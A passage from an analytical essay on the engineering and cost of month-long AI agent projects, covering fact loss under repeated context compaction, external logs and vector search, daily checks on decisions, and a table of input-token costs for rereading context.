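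Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, because a fact that appears in one summary is more likely to appear in the next. If a fact has an 80% chance of surviving the first compaction and a 99.9% chance of surviving each later one, it has a 70% chance of surviving the month. The risk is greatest for details that don't seem important at first, which summaries preserved poorly in Lencevicius's tests.

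A record outside the context window avoids this repeated loss. At four bytes per token, a log of all 130 million tokens takes up about half a gigabyte, and a vector index adds about another gigabyte. If search works equally well as the log grows, an agent that finds the fact 95% of the time on the first day will still do so on the last. The agent still has to know there is something to look for, so a practical design would keep a short list of current goals, decisions and file locations in every summary and leave the details in the log. It would also date each decision so the agent doesn't follow one it has since reversed.

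The project also needs checks along the way, because one bad decision can spoil everything built on it. If an agent chooses the wrong method on day 3 and nobody notices until day 30, it may have to redo 27 days of work. A dependable daily check would limit the loss to about a day. Software projects can often use tests as checks. Research projects often have to devise their own checks, and the evaluations that METR's staff found useless suggest that models are still bad at doing so.

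Finally, the agent's rereading of its own work must be affordable, since every call sends the current context again. The first row of the table uses the Bun port's ratio of tokens read to tokens written, and the second assumes a much longer average context. Both rows assume 130 million written tokens and Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount on 92% of the input, the share that qualified in the Bun port. Neither row includes the charge for writing.

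| Tokens read per token written | Total read | At full price | With the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 15 billion | $146,000 | $25,000 |
| 1,000 | 130 billion | $1.3 million | $223,000 |

OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, or $72,000 over 30 days. The cheaper project is well within that budget, and the more expensive one costs three times that amount. Keeping the working context short therefore matters even when the model could read more. Rereading the entire log once would cost about $1,300 at Astra's full price, so an agent could do it every week but not before every step. At the 25 cents per million tokens that Zhang and colleagues estimated for GPT-5-mini in their work on recursive models, the same pass would cost about $32. A small model could do this if it could be trusted to recognise which old details matter now.
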